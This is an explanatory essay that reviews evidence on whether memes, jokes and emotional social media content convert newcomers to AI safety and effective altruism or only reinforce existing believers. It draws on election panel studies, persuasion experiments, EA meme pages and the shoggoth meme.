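# Do memes and emotional social media content win people over to AI safety and effective altruism?

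## What it means to change a mind or to reinforce a belief

Effective altruism is a social movement and a body of ideas about doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. Its supporters use evidence and argument to compare causes, and many work on global health, farmed animal welfare or preventing catastrophes. AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Both communities worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many of their members think that advanced AI poses such a risk and that too few outsiders know the arguments for this view.

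Long-form material (books, essays, lectures, podcasts and longer videos) sets out an argument and the reasons for it. Memetic outreach spreads ideas through short content meant to be shared, such as image jokes, comic posts and brief emotional clips. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation, roughly as a gene passes from parent to child. Mike Godwin spoke of internet memes in 1993, when jokes and catchphrases were spreading on early message boards, and most people now use the word for a captioned picture that users copy, alter and pass on. In either sense, a meme succeeds when many people copy it, whether or not they believe it.

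Supporters of outreach through memes say that it reaches people who will never read a book. Critics answer that it mostly entertains people who already agree, or that it has poor fidelity, meaning that the audience comes away with a different idea from the one the author meant. Much of this disagreement depends on what it would mean for a meme to "work".

Imagine a two-panel cartoon. In the first panel, a chief executive tells reporters that the company's new AI might end humanity. In the second, the executive asks them to hold their questions until after the product launch. One viewer laughs, shares it and forgets it by lunch, so the cartoon has won only attention. A nurse who had never heard that AI developers talk about extinction looks the matter up and comes to think the danger is real. This is conversion, in which a person adopts a new view because of the content. The nurse was also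 a newcomer, someone who had heard little or nothing of the idea and did not hold it. A programmer who was already worried becomes surer and feels more at home among people who get the joke, which is reinforcement. A student who has agreed for two years finally writes to a member of parliament, which is a change in behavior but not in opinion.

The platform would record four views and perhaps four likes. A movement may have good reason to want all of these outcomes, and a letter from someone who already believed could be worth more than a slight change in a stranger's opinion. But only the nurse's case is evidence that memes win people over.

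### The 1940 election study

Social scientists drew this distinction long before the internet. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (2025), in *H επιλογή του πολίτη*, the Greek edition of their 1944 book *The People's Choice*, describe a study of the 1940 US presidential contest between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County, Ohio. From May to November, a research team interviewed the same panel of about 600 residents seven times, which revealed changes that ordinary polls miss. In October, 42% of those who named a party meant to vote Democratic, and in November 41% of those who voted did so. Overall support therefore looked almost unchanged, but 13% of the respondents had not done what they said they would. Jeřábek (2000), in *Panelové šetření*, a Czech account of the method, adds that the team also interviewed three separate samples of 600 people to check whether repeated interviewing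 was changing the answers.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues sorted the changes by first working out which party each person's background favoured, using economic position, religion and whether the person lived in town or country. They then compared each person's voting intention in May with their intention in October.

| Effect | What happened between May and October | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Kept the same party | 53% |
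| Activation | Went from undecided to the party their background favoured | 14% |
| Conversion | Went from undecided, or from the party their background favoured, to the opposite party | 8% |
| Partial conversion | Went from a party to undecided | 6% |
| Reconversion | Returned from the opposite party to the one their background favoured | 3% |
| No effect | Stayed undecided | 16% |

Jeřábek gives the same figures, but adds partial conversion and reconversion together as 9%. The 53% counted as reinforced are the people whose intention was the same at both dates, and many of them would have kept it without a campaign. Lazarsfeld and colleagues therefore called this reinforcement "potential" and treated the number as a maximum. They thought the 8% counted as converted was also too high, because a finer measure of background would have moved some of the converts into the activated group. People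 who had been undecided in May made up six of those eight percentage points. Only 2% of the panel switched from the party their background favoured to the other one.

In the everyday sense of conversion, however, the table could count more than 8% of the panel as converted. Activated voters also ended up with a preference they had not stated in May, and together with the converts and the reconverted they make up 25% of the panel. Lazarsfeld and colleagues thought activation brought out a loyalty that voters already had. That is plausible for a lifelong churchgoer in a Republican farming district, but less plausible for someone hearing for the first time that AI could cause human extinction, who may have no existing loyalty on the issue.

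The interviews suggest that real changes of sides were rare. The Republicans' main argument against Roosevelt was that he was seeking a third term. Lazarsfeld and colleagues looked for voters this argument had converted, counting only those who had voted for Roosevelt in 1936, had no plans in May to vote Republican, and still thought him a good president. Fifteen of those who moved to Willkie met these conditions. Six gave the third term as their only reason, but five of those six had mixed backgrounds that leaned Republican anyway. The one clear case was a poor Catholic carpenter who feared that Roosevelt wanted to become a dictator. Reinforcement was easier to find. For example, a young Democrat on a low income heard Roosevelt list his administration's achievements on the radio and said she had had no idea he had done so much.

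Joseph Klapper turned such results into a general thesis, best known from the 1960 book *The Effects of Mass Communication*. Klapper (1957) had already proposed in an article, *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, that the media are more likely to reinforce people's existing tendencies than to change them, whether in voting, public taste or delinquency. People choose messages that suit them, interpret them in light of what they already think, and remember the congenial parts best. Their friends, who tend to share their opinions, reinforce those opinions further. Klapper wrote that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in the 1940 study. The table gives a ratio of less than seven to one, and the ratio is near ten only if conversion is limited to the 5% who switched from one party to the other.

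The thesis became more absolute as it spread. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, a look back at the 1960 book, recalls "reinforcement, not change!" as a slogan of countless student essays. Klapper's own claim was more qualified. Papacharissi points out that his 1960 conclusions left room for indirect and long-term media effects, and his 1957 article allowed for direct effects where the usual filters are not operating. Such direct effects seem possible on a subject where neither people nor their friends have a settled view. Later scholars also narrowed the claim. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, report criticism that the 1940 findings come from one Ohio county in one year and cannot serve as universal laws. Iyengar and Simon, reviewing newer research, found campaigns more potent than most people believed, partly because researchers had begun to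 run experiments and to consider what voters learn and which issues they think about.

### Why a control group matters

Experiments matter here because the Erie County study had no comparison group of voters whom the campaign hadn't reached. Of the people who voted Democratic in 1936, 21% had left the party by May 1940, before the campaign began, and another 8% left between May and October. The monthly rate was higher during the campaign, so the campaign probably had some effect, but some of the 8% would presumably have left anyway.

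In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after they see some content, often with no control group for comparison. A control group consists of randomly chosen participants who do not see the content, which lets researchers subtract the effect of anything else that was changing minds at the time.

Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people whether they think AI could cause human extinction, then randomly choose 5,000 of them to see the cartoon about the chief executive. The other 5,000 are the control group. At the start, 2,000 people in each group (40%) say yes. During the following week, a well-known scientist talks about the danger on television. When the researchers ask again, 2,300 people who saw the cartoon (46%) and 2,200 people in the control group (44%) say yes. If the researchers had surveyed only the people who saw the cartoon, they would have attributed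 the whole rise from 40% to 46% to it. But the share saying yes rose by four percentage points in the control group too, so the cartoon accounts for only two of the six points.

The figure of two is in percentage points, the unit for the difference between one percentage and another. The viewers' rise from 40% to 46% is six percentage points, but it is an increase of 15 per cent, because six is 15% of 40. Confusing percentage points with per cent can reverse a comparison. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) gives an example from American polls on same-sex marriage between 2001 and 2019. Support rose by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, but relative to where each party started, the Republican increase was larger, at 76% against 65%.

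A single follow-up also leaves persistence open, meaning the share of a change that is still there days, weeks or months later.

### Two ways of preaching to the converted

Suppose a meme page has run for a year, and its only visible result is that people who already feared AI now fear it more. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

Memes may get a response only from people who already believe, for two reasons. The first is selection, in which people's own choices or a platform's ranking determine who sees the content. If only believers see the memes, only believers can respond to them. The second is differential response, in which believers and sceptics both see the memes but only believers are moved. Sceptics are unmoved or even turn further against the idea, and researchers call the latter reaction backlash or backfire. The two problems look the same from outside but call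 for opposite remedies. If the problem is selection, an organiser should keep the jokes and show them to new people. If it is differential response, showing new people the same jokes will waste money, and the jokes have to change.

The 1940 panel contains strong evidence that voters chose what they saw and heard along party lines. Although Republican material in Erie County outnumbered Democratic material by more than two to one, about two thirds of the steady voters in the two parties were exposed to more from their own side, and only about one in five to more from the other. The keenest partisans had the most one-sided exposure. Those who followed the campaign most closely had mostly made up their minds, and the people most open to conversion read and heard the least. Jeřábek calls this a paradox, since campaigners most wanted to reach undecided voters.

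The other side's message may also have won people over when it did reach them. People with Republican backgrounds who encountered mainly Democratic propaganda voted Democratic more often than those who encountered mainly Republican propaganda, and the reverse was true of people with Democratic backgrounds. But these voters had chosen what to listen to, and some may already have been changing sides before they heard it.

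Random assignment removes that doubt, and the political scientist Alexander Coppock has used it many times. In a dissertation with 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) reported that people's views moved slightly in the direction of the information they were given, whatever they had believed beforehand. The 2021 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* illustrates this with an experiment on tax. Coppock and two collaborators gave some participants a newspaper article of about 1,000 words in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 workers on an online job site, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 and 0.29 points respectively.

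Both parties moved towards the senator's position, although Democrats had started well below Republicans. The shifts were unequal. Republicans moved about twice as far, and the rise among Democratic professionals is small enough to be chance. Coppock accepts that sizes vary and that strict equality is easy to disprove. The firmer claim is that people on opposite sides do not move in opposite directions, and that a typical article or video shifts each side by about five percentage points. In the finished book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) calls backfire "rare to nonexistent" and lists the Erie County study among older works that claimed to find it. Eight panel members in that study gave a speech by Willkie as their reason for changing their vote, and four of them changed to Roosevelt. This is weak evidence compared with a series of randomised experiments, because there were only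 eight people and they had chosen what to listen to.

If believers and sceptics respond in roughly the same way to the same argument, differences in how they respond cannot explain much of the gap between their views. The gap may instead exist because they have seen different arguments. Coppock names this unequal exposure as one of the two most likely reasons why groups disagree so widely. The first question about a meme page is therefore who follows it. If nearly all its followers are already worried about AI, it can convert very few people, even if its memes are good.

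Coppock also suspects group cues, which are messages about which side supports what. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican support usually rises and Democratic support falls. The parallel pattern holds for facts and arguments, but Coppock does not extend it to group cues. Memes may rely on these cues more than newspaper articles do, because a joke full of a community's private references contains few reasons and strongly signals who belongs. Participants in these experiments were also given a whole article to read, whereas a sceptic on a phone can scroll past a meme in half a second. For memetic outreach, selection is the better explanation to consider first, but an insider joke could still fail to appeal to outsiders who see it.

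## Meme pages and the argument over them

Facebook meme groups often exist so that a particular set of people can laugh at themselves. The Brown Daily Herald (2017) described one at Brown University, the "Brown Dank Stash of Memes for Unproductive Teens", which had just over 13,400 members eleven months after a student started it. ("Dank" is half-ironic slang for a meme that is odd or very funny.) Every post needed approval from the group's administrators, who tried to keep out generic jokes. Matthew Ellis, a graduate student of new media at Brown, said the memes were "designed for an in-group specifically".

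### Dank EA Memes

Effective altruism, or EA, has its own Facebook group of this kind, Dank EA Memes. Evan Gaensbauer has called himself the group's "go-to administrator" in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The group was running by 2020, when some people reached a survey of the movement through it. A forum user once estimated that it was about a fiftieth the size of a philosophy meme page with some 250,000 followers, which would mean roughly 5,000 members.

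Many of the movement's jokes depend on knowing its institutions. In *What is your favorite EA meme?*, a forum thread, one user recalls the "much laughter" in the group over the website of the Centre for Applied Eschatology. Eschatology is the study of the end of the world, and the site parodies research centres that work to prevent it. An image in the thread rates MIRI as 180% and ALLFED as 240% as effective as GiveDirectly. To follow it, a reader has to know that MIRI studies the dangers of advanced AI, that ALLFED plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and that GiveDirectly gives cash to people in poverty. It also helps to know that effective altruists often compare other charities with cash transfers. Even an insider objected to the image, because very few people would agree with the numbers.

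Readers need just one piece of background to understand a popular post from the movement's main Facebook group. *EA Facebook Group Greatest Hits*, a list of the 50 posts with the most reactions, includes a 2017 link to a BBC story about a groom who saved a child from drowning in a river. The user who posted it added only, "Someone send this photo to Peter Singer!" Singer is the philosopher who asked whether you should wade into a pond to save a drowning child if it would ruin your clothes. Almost everyone says yes, and Singer argues that we should then also give up a similar amount of money to save children far away. Readers who don't know the argument see a brave groom but miss that he is acting it out in his wedding suit.

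The 2020 EA Survey offers some indirect evidence about who follows Dank EA Memes, because it recorded the link each respondent used to reach the survey. In Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of the results, 60 of 2,056 respondents (2.9%) came through "Social media (FB/memes)". The table compares them with respondents who came through some of the other links.

| Route to the survey | Respondents | Average engagement with EA (1 to 5) | Put animal welfare at or level with the top |
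|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity | 465 | 2.9 | 15% |
| EA Forum | 407 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Local groups | 313 | 3.6 | 20% |
| Social media (FB/memes) | 60 | 3.6 | 31% |
| Reddit | 35 | 2.8 | 20% |
| All routes | 2,044 | 3.4 | 19% |

The total in the last row leaves out 12 people who came by miscellaneous routes. Respondents rated their own engagement, and the social media group was more like members of local groups than like people arriving from 80,000 Hours or Reddit. A page that mostly introduced strangers to the movement might send less engaged people. But the category combines Dank EA Memes with the main EA Facebook group, the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) Facebook presence and Hangouts chats, so the meme group's share of the 60 could be small. Someone who had only just heard of effective altruism would also have had little reason to fill in a long survey about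 it.

The differences are also uncertain. With 60 people, a gap of 0.2 in average engagement could easily be chance, and the 31% has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. More importantly, the 2.9% records how people reached the survey, not how they joined the movement. Someone won over by a meme might have reached the survey through a newsletter, while a member of ten years might have clicked a link in a meme group. The 2.9% therefore doesn't estimate how many people memes bring in, though it does confirm that some committed members spend time in these groups.

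### AI Safety Memes and the shoggoth

The AI Safety Memes account on X goes by the name "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes", an inside joke. "AI safety" can refer to anything from rude chatbots to human extinction, so some people who worry about extinction adopted the clumsier word "notkilleveryoneism" to make clear which problem they meant.

The account is the main source for an index of memes that Victor Li and other volunteers compiled for AI Safety Info, a website that explains AI risk. *AI Safety Memes Wiki*, the post announcing the index, justifies it on the grounds that a good meme makes an important point easy to remember and share. According to *AI Safety Public Materials*, a list of such posts, the announcement appeared in July 2024 and received 37 points and two comments. Those numbers reflect one forum's interest in an index and don't show who follows the account on X. A follower count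 would not be much better, because it would not separate newcomers from people who were already frightened.

The best-documented AI safety meme is the shoggoth. On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT launched, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two shoggoths, shapeless, many-eyed monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness*. *Meme in AI*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, describes one as labelled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model, and the other as wearing a small smiley-face mask and labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. The drawing suggests that this training makes a model seem friendly but leaves something strange and poorly understood underneath.

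A viewer who knows neither Lovecraft nor RLHF will miss most of this. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Lambert adds that shoggoths in the story were servants who rebelled against their creators. The lecture also includes a more detailed version of the picture that @anthrupad posted in February 2023. In that version, the monster stands for the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, a small human face stands for training on example answers, and the smiley stands for RLHF. The diagram is fairly good for anyone who already knows the stages.

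The picture became popular among people who build AI. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints part of a New York Times article in which the reporter Kevin Roose sees a shoggoth sticker on an AI executive's laptop in San Francisco. The executive calls it "the most important meme in A.I." Lambert shows stickers from a party at a machine learning conference in December 2025, three years after the first drawing.

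The meme also spread beyond that circle. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, reports that the original post had about 70,800 views and 621 likes after two months. Elon Musk posted a version in February 2023 that got 72,000 likes, more than a hundred times as many, before he deleted it. His caption began "As an AI language model", the phrase ChatGPT often used to open its refusals, so anyone who had used the chatbot could enjoy the joke without knowing how companies trained it.

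Two reader comments under the encyclopedia entry suggest what people took from its picture of a monster behind a mask. One, with 30 votes, complains that popular chatbots are "WAY too restricted" to be enjoyable. The other, with 18 votes, predicts that most laypeople will think the picture facetious, and insists that it is an entirely serious attempt to explain what these systems are. Two comments are too few to represent the audience, but the first is close to the opposite of a safety message, because it objects to the restrictions that the mask represents.

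Specialists don't agree on the meaning either. Farrell and Shalizi, in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, use the monster to argue that language models are akin to markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. In March 2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked whether there was any "real" shoggoth or only a pile of masks. The writer Gwern replied that something beneath the masks must be doing the acting. Lambert treats the question as open, since training might hide a stable agent, select one character from many, or build a character in a system that has no single self. The drawing suggests the first possibility, and a newcomer would not learn about the others from it.

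### The argument from fidelity

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave this kind of loss of meaning as its main reason for distrusting mass outreach. Vaughan (2017), writing for CEA in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compares it to the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. But people may misunderstand effective altruism even if they hear every word correctly, because its ideas are numerous, nuanced and connected, and a short message has to leave most of them out.

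Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can explore them, how much useful feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A heated political discussion on Twitter fails on all four, while a long personal conversation does well on them. Vaughan's main example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Academic work on it covers who would otherwise have taken the job, which careers suit which people, and what skills a job builds for later. After early supporters gave journalists simplified accounts, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

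Hardly anyone disputes that short messages lose detail, but the case against using them also needs the premise that a poor first impression is worse than none. Vaughan takes this premise from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* also lists among the organisation's working tools. The model separates awareness, how much people know of an idea, from inclination, how favourably they feel towards it. In this model, raising awareness without raising inclination can bring in more supporters at first but lower the number who could ever join.

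Suppose 1,000 people would like effective altruism if someone explained it well. A headline about Wall Street reaches all of them, and 60 join, while 400 decide that the movement is for bankers and stop listening. Over the same period, long conversations reach only 100 people, and half of them join. The headline wins ten more recruits, but if people who reject the movement never reconsider, it can eventually recruit at most 600 of the original 1,000, compared with 950 if it had relied on conversations. If most of the 400 would listen again when a friend explained the idea properly, the headline has done little harm.

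The model does not test whether they would. *Effective outreach* (rsturrock, 2021) proposed a study to find out, but it has no results. Researchers would randomly assign people to read strong arguments for effective altruism, weak ones or something unrelated, and then measure how receptive they were to its principles. If bad arguments act like a vaccine, the people who read weak ones should be less receptive than those who read something unrelated. Vaughan also wrote that the model holds under certain assumptions, and was unsure whether the movement's ideas would become diluted over time. In a later forum comment, Vaughan added that some misunderstandings do less harm than others and that effective giving is a relatively low-risk idea to spread. By that standard, a joke about comparing charities is safer than a joke about AI and extinction, which, if misunderstood, could turn people against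 a policy or towards despair.

*Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a forum post by a campaigner with more than six years' experience of social media, is the most direct reply to the model. It accepts nearly all of the model, and agrees that conversations, books and podcasts should be the backbone of outreach, but rejects the conclusion. The campaigner argues that even if the movement stays off social media, other people will describe it there, and strangers will get to know an "almost you", a version that is slightly or badly wrong. The campaigner therefore wants the movement to have official accounts that state its positions in plain language, and strongly supports the existing EA memes on Twitter.

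Good evidence supports the first half of this reply. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known followers of effective altruism. Know Your Meme records a wave of mocking memes, including a tweet saying the movement's core principle was that you can "steal, cheat, and murder" to fund a charity. The tweet got 1,221 likes, about twice as many as the first shoggoth. The reply's second half, that official accounts would have given people a better impression, rests on the campaigner's professional judgement. An official reply might correct the joke or just show it to more people.

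### Do platforms reward the most extreme version?

In 2026 a forum user who had worked on growing technology products added a complaint about the platforms themselves. Effective altruism asks people to slow down, distrust their first reaction and think about probabilities, while platforms do best when people react emotionally at once and share with almost no effort. The user argued that an idea from effective altruism therefore goes viral only after someone has reduced it to a provocative soundbite, and that ranking systems favour the most extreme version. On this view, a movement that tries to spread its ideas this way distorts them and attracts people who came for a fight, whom its researchers then spend hours correcting.

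The premise about ranking is empirical, and the user supported it with impressions of recent debates about longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future should be a priority) and about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Testing it would mean comparing the reach of mild and extreme versions of the same claim. Recent warnings about AI allow a rough comparison. A Fortune (2026) article on why Jacob Coxon's warning of an AI apocalypse spread so widely counts it as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from leading AI labs since 2023. Apart from its number of views, Coxon's warning differed in that Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Similar alarms had spread less, so the extremity of the claim cannot alone explain its reach. The endorsements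 may have helped, although they could equally have come because the post had already spread widely.

A TikTok video about effective altruism is a more awkward case for both sides. Charlie G, a forum user, reported that it had over 100,000 likes and, by TikTok's count, almost a million views. In three minutes, its creator explains Singer's drowning child thought experiment, describes people who made great sacrifices for strangers, and then criticizes the movement. The creator describes a richly funded branch that spends millions on AI safety conferences, and suggests being suspicious of people who conclude that the most important work is the work they would most enjoy.

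Charlie G at first called the claim about conferences pretty inaccurate. Another user replied that over half of the movement's large San Francisco Bay Area conference was probably about AI safety, that the conference did cost millions, and that the video was better than most criticism of effective altruism. Charlie G withdrew the objection and said it came partly from defensiveness. A third user, who had joined the discussion before watching the video, then watched it and said every factual claim was correct. Charlie G still thought the video would encourage people who believe that nobody can improve the world, because it described the sacrifices of early effective altruists without mentioning any good they had done.

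The video therefore doesn't fit the claim that only soundbites go viral. It was critical, but several committed members of the movement found it thoughtful, and one thought its account of Singer was better than most. One video can't show what usually does well on TikTok, but people who knew the subject well disagreed about whether this one distorted it, which shows how hard fidelity is to judge. The video also supports the campaigner's point that outsiders will explain the movement whether or not its members do.

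No one knows how the million views affected people's opinions. Some commenters were hostile to effective altruism, but people who choose to comment may not be typical viewers, and these may have disliked it before watching. Likes are no better as evidence, since a viewer can like the explanation of Singer and ignore the criticism, or the other way round.

### Can a short post be a first step?

The case for memes is that people have to come across effective altruism somewhere before they will look for a book or podcast about it. One forum user thought there was a small chance that the right meme would reach the right person in the right context, and that the movement might otherwise never have that person. This is possible, but the argument gives no indication of how often it happens, or how many of those people would have found the movement by another route a year later.

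Supporters also argue that some ideas are "memable". Their examples are a graph in which the same donation helps 100 times more people at one charity than at another, and a chart suggesting that fusion power is late because governments never paid for it. Some strips from the web comics xkcd and SMBC still circulate years after they first appeared. A graph can convey one comparison quickly, and the 100-fold difference is close to the central idea of effective altruism. But the evidence for a comparison is harder to fit in a graph, and the user who offered the fusion chart had not checked whether it was accurate.

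Other ideas may be hard to compress into a meme. *Anti-memes*, a LessWrong post on existential risk, borrows a term from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy for "an idea that, by its very nature, resists being known." People forget such an idea even after someone has explained it to them. The post describes the concept as useful for explaining AI safety. If that is right, the memes that spread best may leave out the parts of the argument that newcomers most need. Researchers could test both claims by showing people a graph or a cartoon and asking them a day later to explain its point. Experiments on humour have examined a related question, whether a joke persuades the people who see it.

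Even a poor summary could be worth posting if it leads people to a good one. Supporters compare short posts to a hook. One user gave the example of channels such as Kurzgesagt, which publish both long videos and short clips, but did not know how many viewers moved from one to the other. Some creators doubt that many do. Organisations are nevertheless training people to make this kind of content. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a report on a bootcamp for AI safety influencers, describes the bootcamp's theory of change (how the videos are meant to lead to the intended result) as "multi-tiered and a bit nebulous".

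Trolley Problem Memes, a philosophy page with about 250,000 followers, promoted causes linked to effective altruism. Its jokes play on a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, which suggests its audience was already interested in moral philosophy. Someone who worked on the page for about a year and a half reported the results on the EA Forum. A fundraiser for the Against Malaria Foundation brought in perhaps $3,000, and merchandise about $1,000. Posts promoting veganism or 80,000 Hours had roughly no effect. About two people later said the page had helped interest them in effective altruism.

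Others may have been influenced without writing in, and the page's jokes were not designed to recruit people. A marketer who read the account suggested inviting followers to join an email list before asking more of them, which the page had apparently not tried. Still, the organisers had the large audience that supporters of memes hope for, and hardly any of their followers looked at something longer when asked.

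## Experiments on whether jokes persuade

No published experiment appears to have tested whether memes about AI safety or effective altruism change newcomers' minds. The closest experiments differ in the message, the audience or the outcome measured. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts that included a reading experiment. (P(doom) is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article on AI that leaves out existential risk. A test of memes would need this kind of random assignment, but these texts were serious and their readers were specialists. Wilson, in *Effective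 AI Outreach*, reports a pilot with 100 participants in which short explainers, rather than jokes, raised concern about AI and support for regulating it.

One large experiment used jokes about AI. In the autumn of 2020, Yeo, Su and colleagues, in *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, showed 2,212 American adults a Twitter conversation started by a fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon. Some saw a cartoon with no joke, while others saw one with a machine that had human features, a piece of satire, or both. The jokes did little to amuse people, and the version they saw explained only about 1.4% of the variation in how amused they were. People who were more amused were also more willing to like, retweet or share the post. But amusement may not have been the cause, because the researchers could randomly assign only the cartoons, and people who are easily amused may also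 share more of everything. Willingness to share the post is also weak evidence of whether anyone thought differently about AI. The cartoon was about self-driving cars, which is a very different topic from human extinction.

The rest of the evidence comes from advertising, health, climate change and politics. It is still useful, because a joke should attract attention or lead people to dismiss the message in much the same way whatever its subject. Climate change, like AI risk, is serious, technical and hard to picture, and some of the political experiments used issues on which few people had firm opinions.

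### How much humour adds on average

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments into an average. They report the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column of the table converts each correlation into something easier to picture. Suppose you pick one person who received a funny message and one who received a serious message. How often would the first person score higher? If humour made no difference, the answer would be 50%. (The conversion assumes groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve.)

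| Outcome | Average correlation | How often the person with the funny message scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 63% |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 57% |
| Intentions to act | 0.09 | 55% |
| Persuasion overall | 0.13 | 57% |

Humour therefore affects what people learn more than what they think or plan to do. A newcomer might learn from a meme that some AI developers worry about extinction, and remember it, without becoming worried themselves.

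Miczo and Zhao reviewed 47 articles in *The Effects of Humor in the Media* and found that most compared funny content with content without humour. A small average effect therefore means that the humour added little to the message. It doesn't show how a funny message compares with no message, which is often the alternative for someone who would never open a book on AI. A joke that persuades no better than a plain paragraph could still be worth making if ten times as many people read it. These experiments can't measure that advantage, because the researchers showed the content to every participant.

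Walter and colleagues also found that persuasion rises with the amount of humour up to a point and then falls. Presumably people miss a faint joke and remember only the joke when it is very strong. This is a problem for outreach through memes, since people who want shares have a reason to make a meme as funny as they can. Humour related to the message also worked better on people who were highly involved in the subject, which is even less encouraging for reaching newcomers. A meme about AI risk is related humour almost by definition, so by this finding it should do best among people who already care about AI.

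Averages can also hide large differences between people. The University of Miami School of Communication's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes research by Nicholas Carcioppolo, who used a survey and an experiment to divide audiences into segments more or less open to persuasion by humour. He found that whether humour works in health messages depends on the audience. An organiser who sees a small average effect therefore still needs to know whether humour persuades the newcomers they want to reach.

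### From attention to "only a joke"

Before a joke can change someone's opinion, they have to notice it, understand it and take its point seriously. The evidence is best that people notice jokes. Skalski (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend in which humour in advertising significantly increased attention and positive feeling. It also cites an earlier review in which funny messages almost always attracted attention and generally did not harm comprehension. But insider memes are generally harder to understand than advertisements.

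A joke may also lower the urge to argue back. Someone who hears "AI could kill everyone" as a plain statement may immediately think of objections, such as that people could unplug the computer. Someone who hears it as a joke may think of fewer, because getting a joke takes some mental effort and enjoying it may make them feel friendlier towards whoever told it. But the humour gives the audience an easy reason to ignore the message. In what researchers call discounting, people understand a message but decide that it was only a joke and need not affect their opinion.

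Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne tested these ideas in two experiments in 2007. In the first, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the material funnier liked Maher more, paid closer attention and argued back less, but they also discounted the message more. These were mostly correlations, and the same pattern could have appeared because students who already agreed with Maher found him funnier. In the second, 204 undergraduates received one of four versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, which differed in how funny they were and whether they named Rock as the source. Students processed the funny and serious versions about equally deeply, but they discounted the funny ones more and were no more persuaded by them at first.

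A week later, the comic version had become more persuasive. This is a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence over time because people remember its content after they have forgotten their reason for dismissing it. For example, someone who dismisses a cartoon about AI executives may remember a week later that people who build AI think it could be dangerous, but forget that the idea came from a cartoon. If this happened reliably, a survey taken straight after people saw a meme would underestimate its effect. But Walter and colleagues' pooled results did not support a sleeper effect for humour, and one experiment with 204 students is weak evidence against those results. Supporters of memes therefore cannot assume that a meme with no immediate effect will persuade people later.

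Discounting seems to happen with image memes too. Lyons (2022), in *Insidiously Trivial*, showed 598 American adults a claim about corruption in a dispute over biofuels, a subject few had strong views on. Some read the claim in a partisan news article, and others saw it in a meme with two lines of bold text over the same photograph. One meme asked whether Republicans were in "big oil's pocket". Participants thought the memes had less influence than the articles on other people, and especially on themselves, and they were less inclined to post their disagreement with the memes. This was true whether or not the message suited their party.

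These people were judging their own susceptibility, and most of them probably underestimated it. Across both formats, they rated the influence on others at 4.8 out of 7 and on themselves at 3.6, but they can't all be less susceptible than other people. Still, the results suggest that people might argue less with a meme because they don't think it is worth answering. Lyons worries that false claims in memes will therefore go uncorrected. An AI safety meme might attract fewer hostile replies, but it would also start fewer of the conversations that the Centre for Effective Altruism considers the best way to explain its ideas.

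### Jokes compared with fear and plain information

AI safety groups that want to reach the public can try to frighten people, inform them or make them laugh. *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (Skurka et al., 2018) compared these approaches for climate change by randomly assigning young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informational video about it, or a control video. Compared with the control video, the frightening and funny videos both strengthened people's intentions to take part in climate activism, but only the frightening one directly increased how risky they thought climate change was. Jokes could therefore encourage people to act without making the danger seem greater.

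*Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment with the same videos and questions and a similar sample. Neither fear nor humour had its original overall effect. Age again changed the effect of humour on perceived risk, and the funny video persuaded only people aged 18 to 21.9. Results for subgroups are often due to chance, but this one is more credible because it appeared twice. The researchers suggest that effects may be hard to reproduce on an issue that is changing quickly. If so, the problem would be at least as serious for AI, where a video could look out of date within months.

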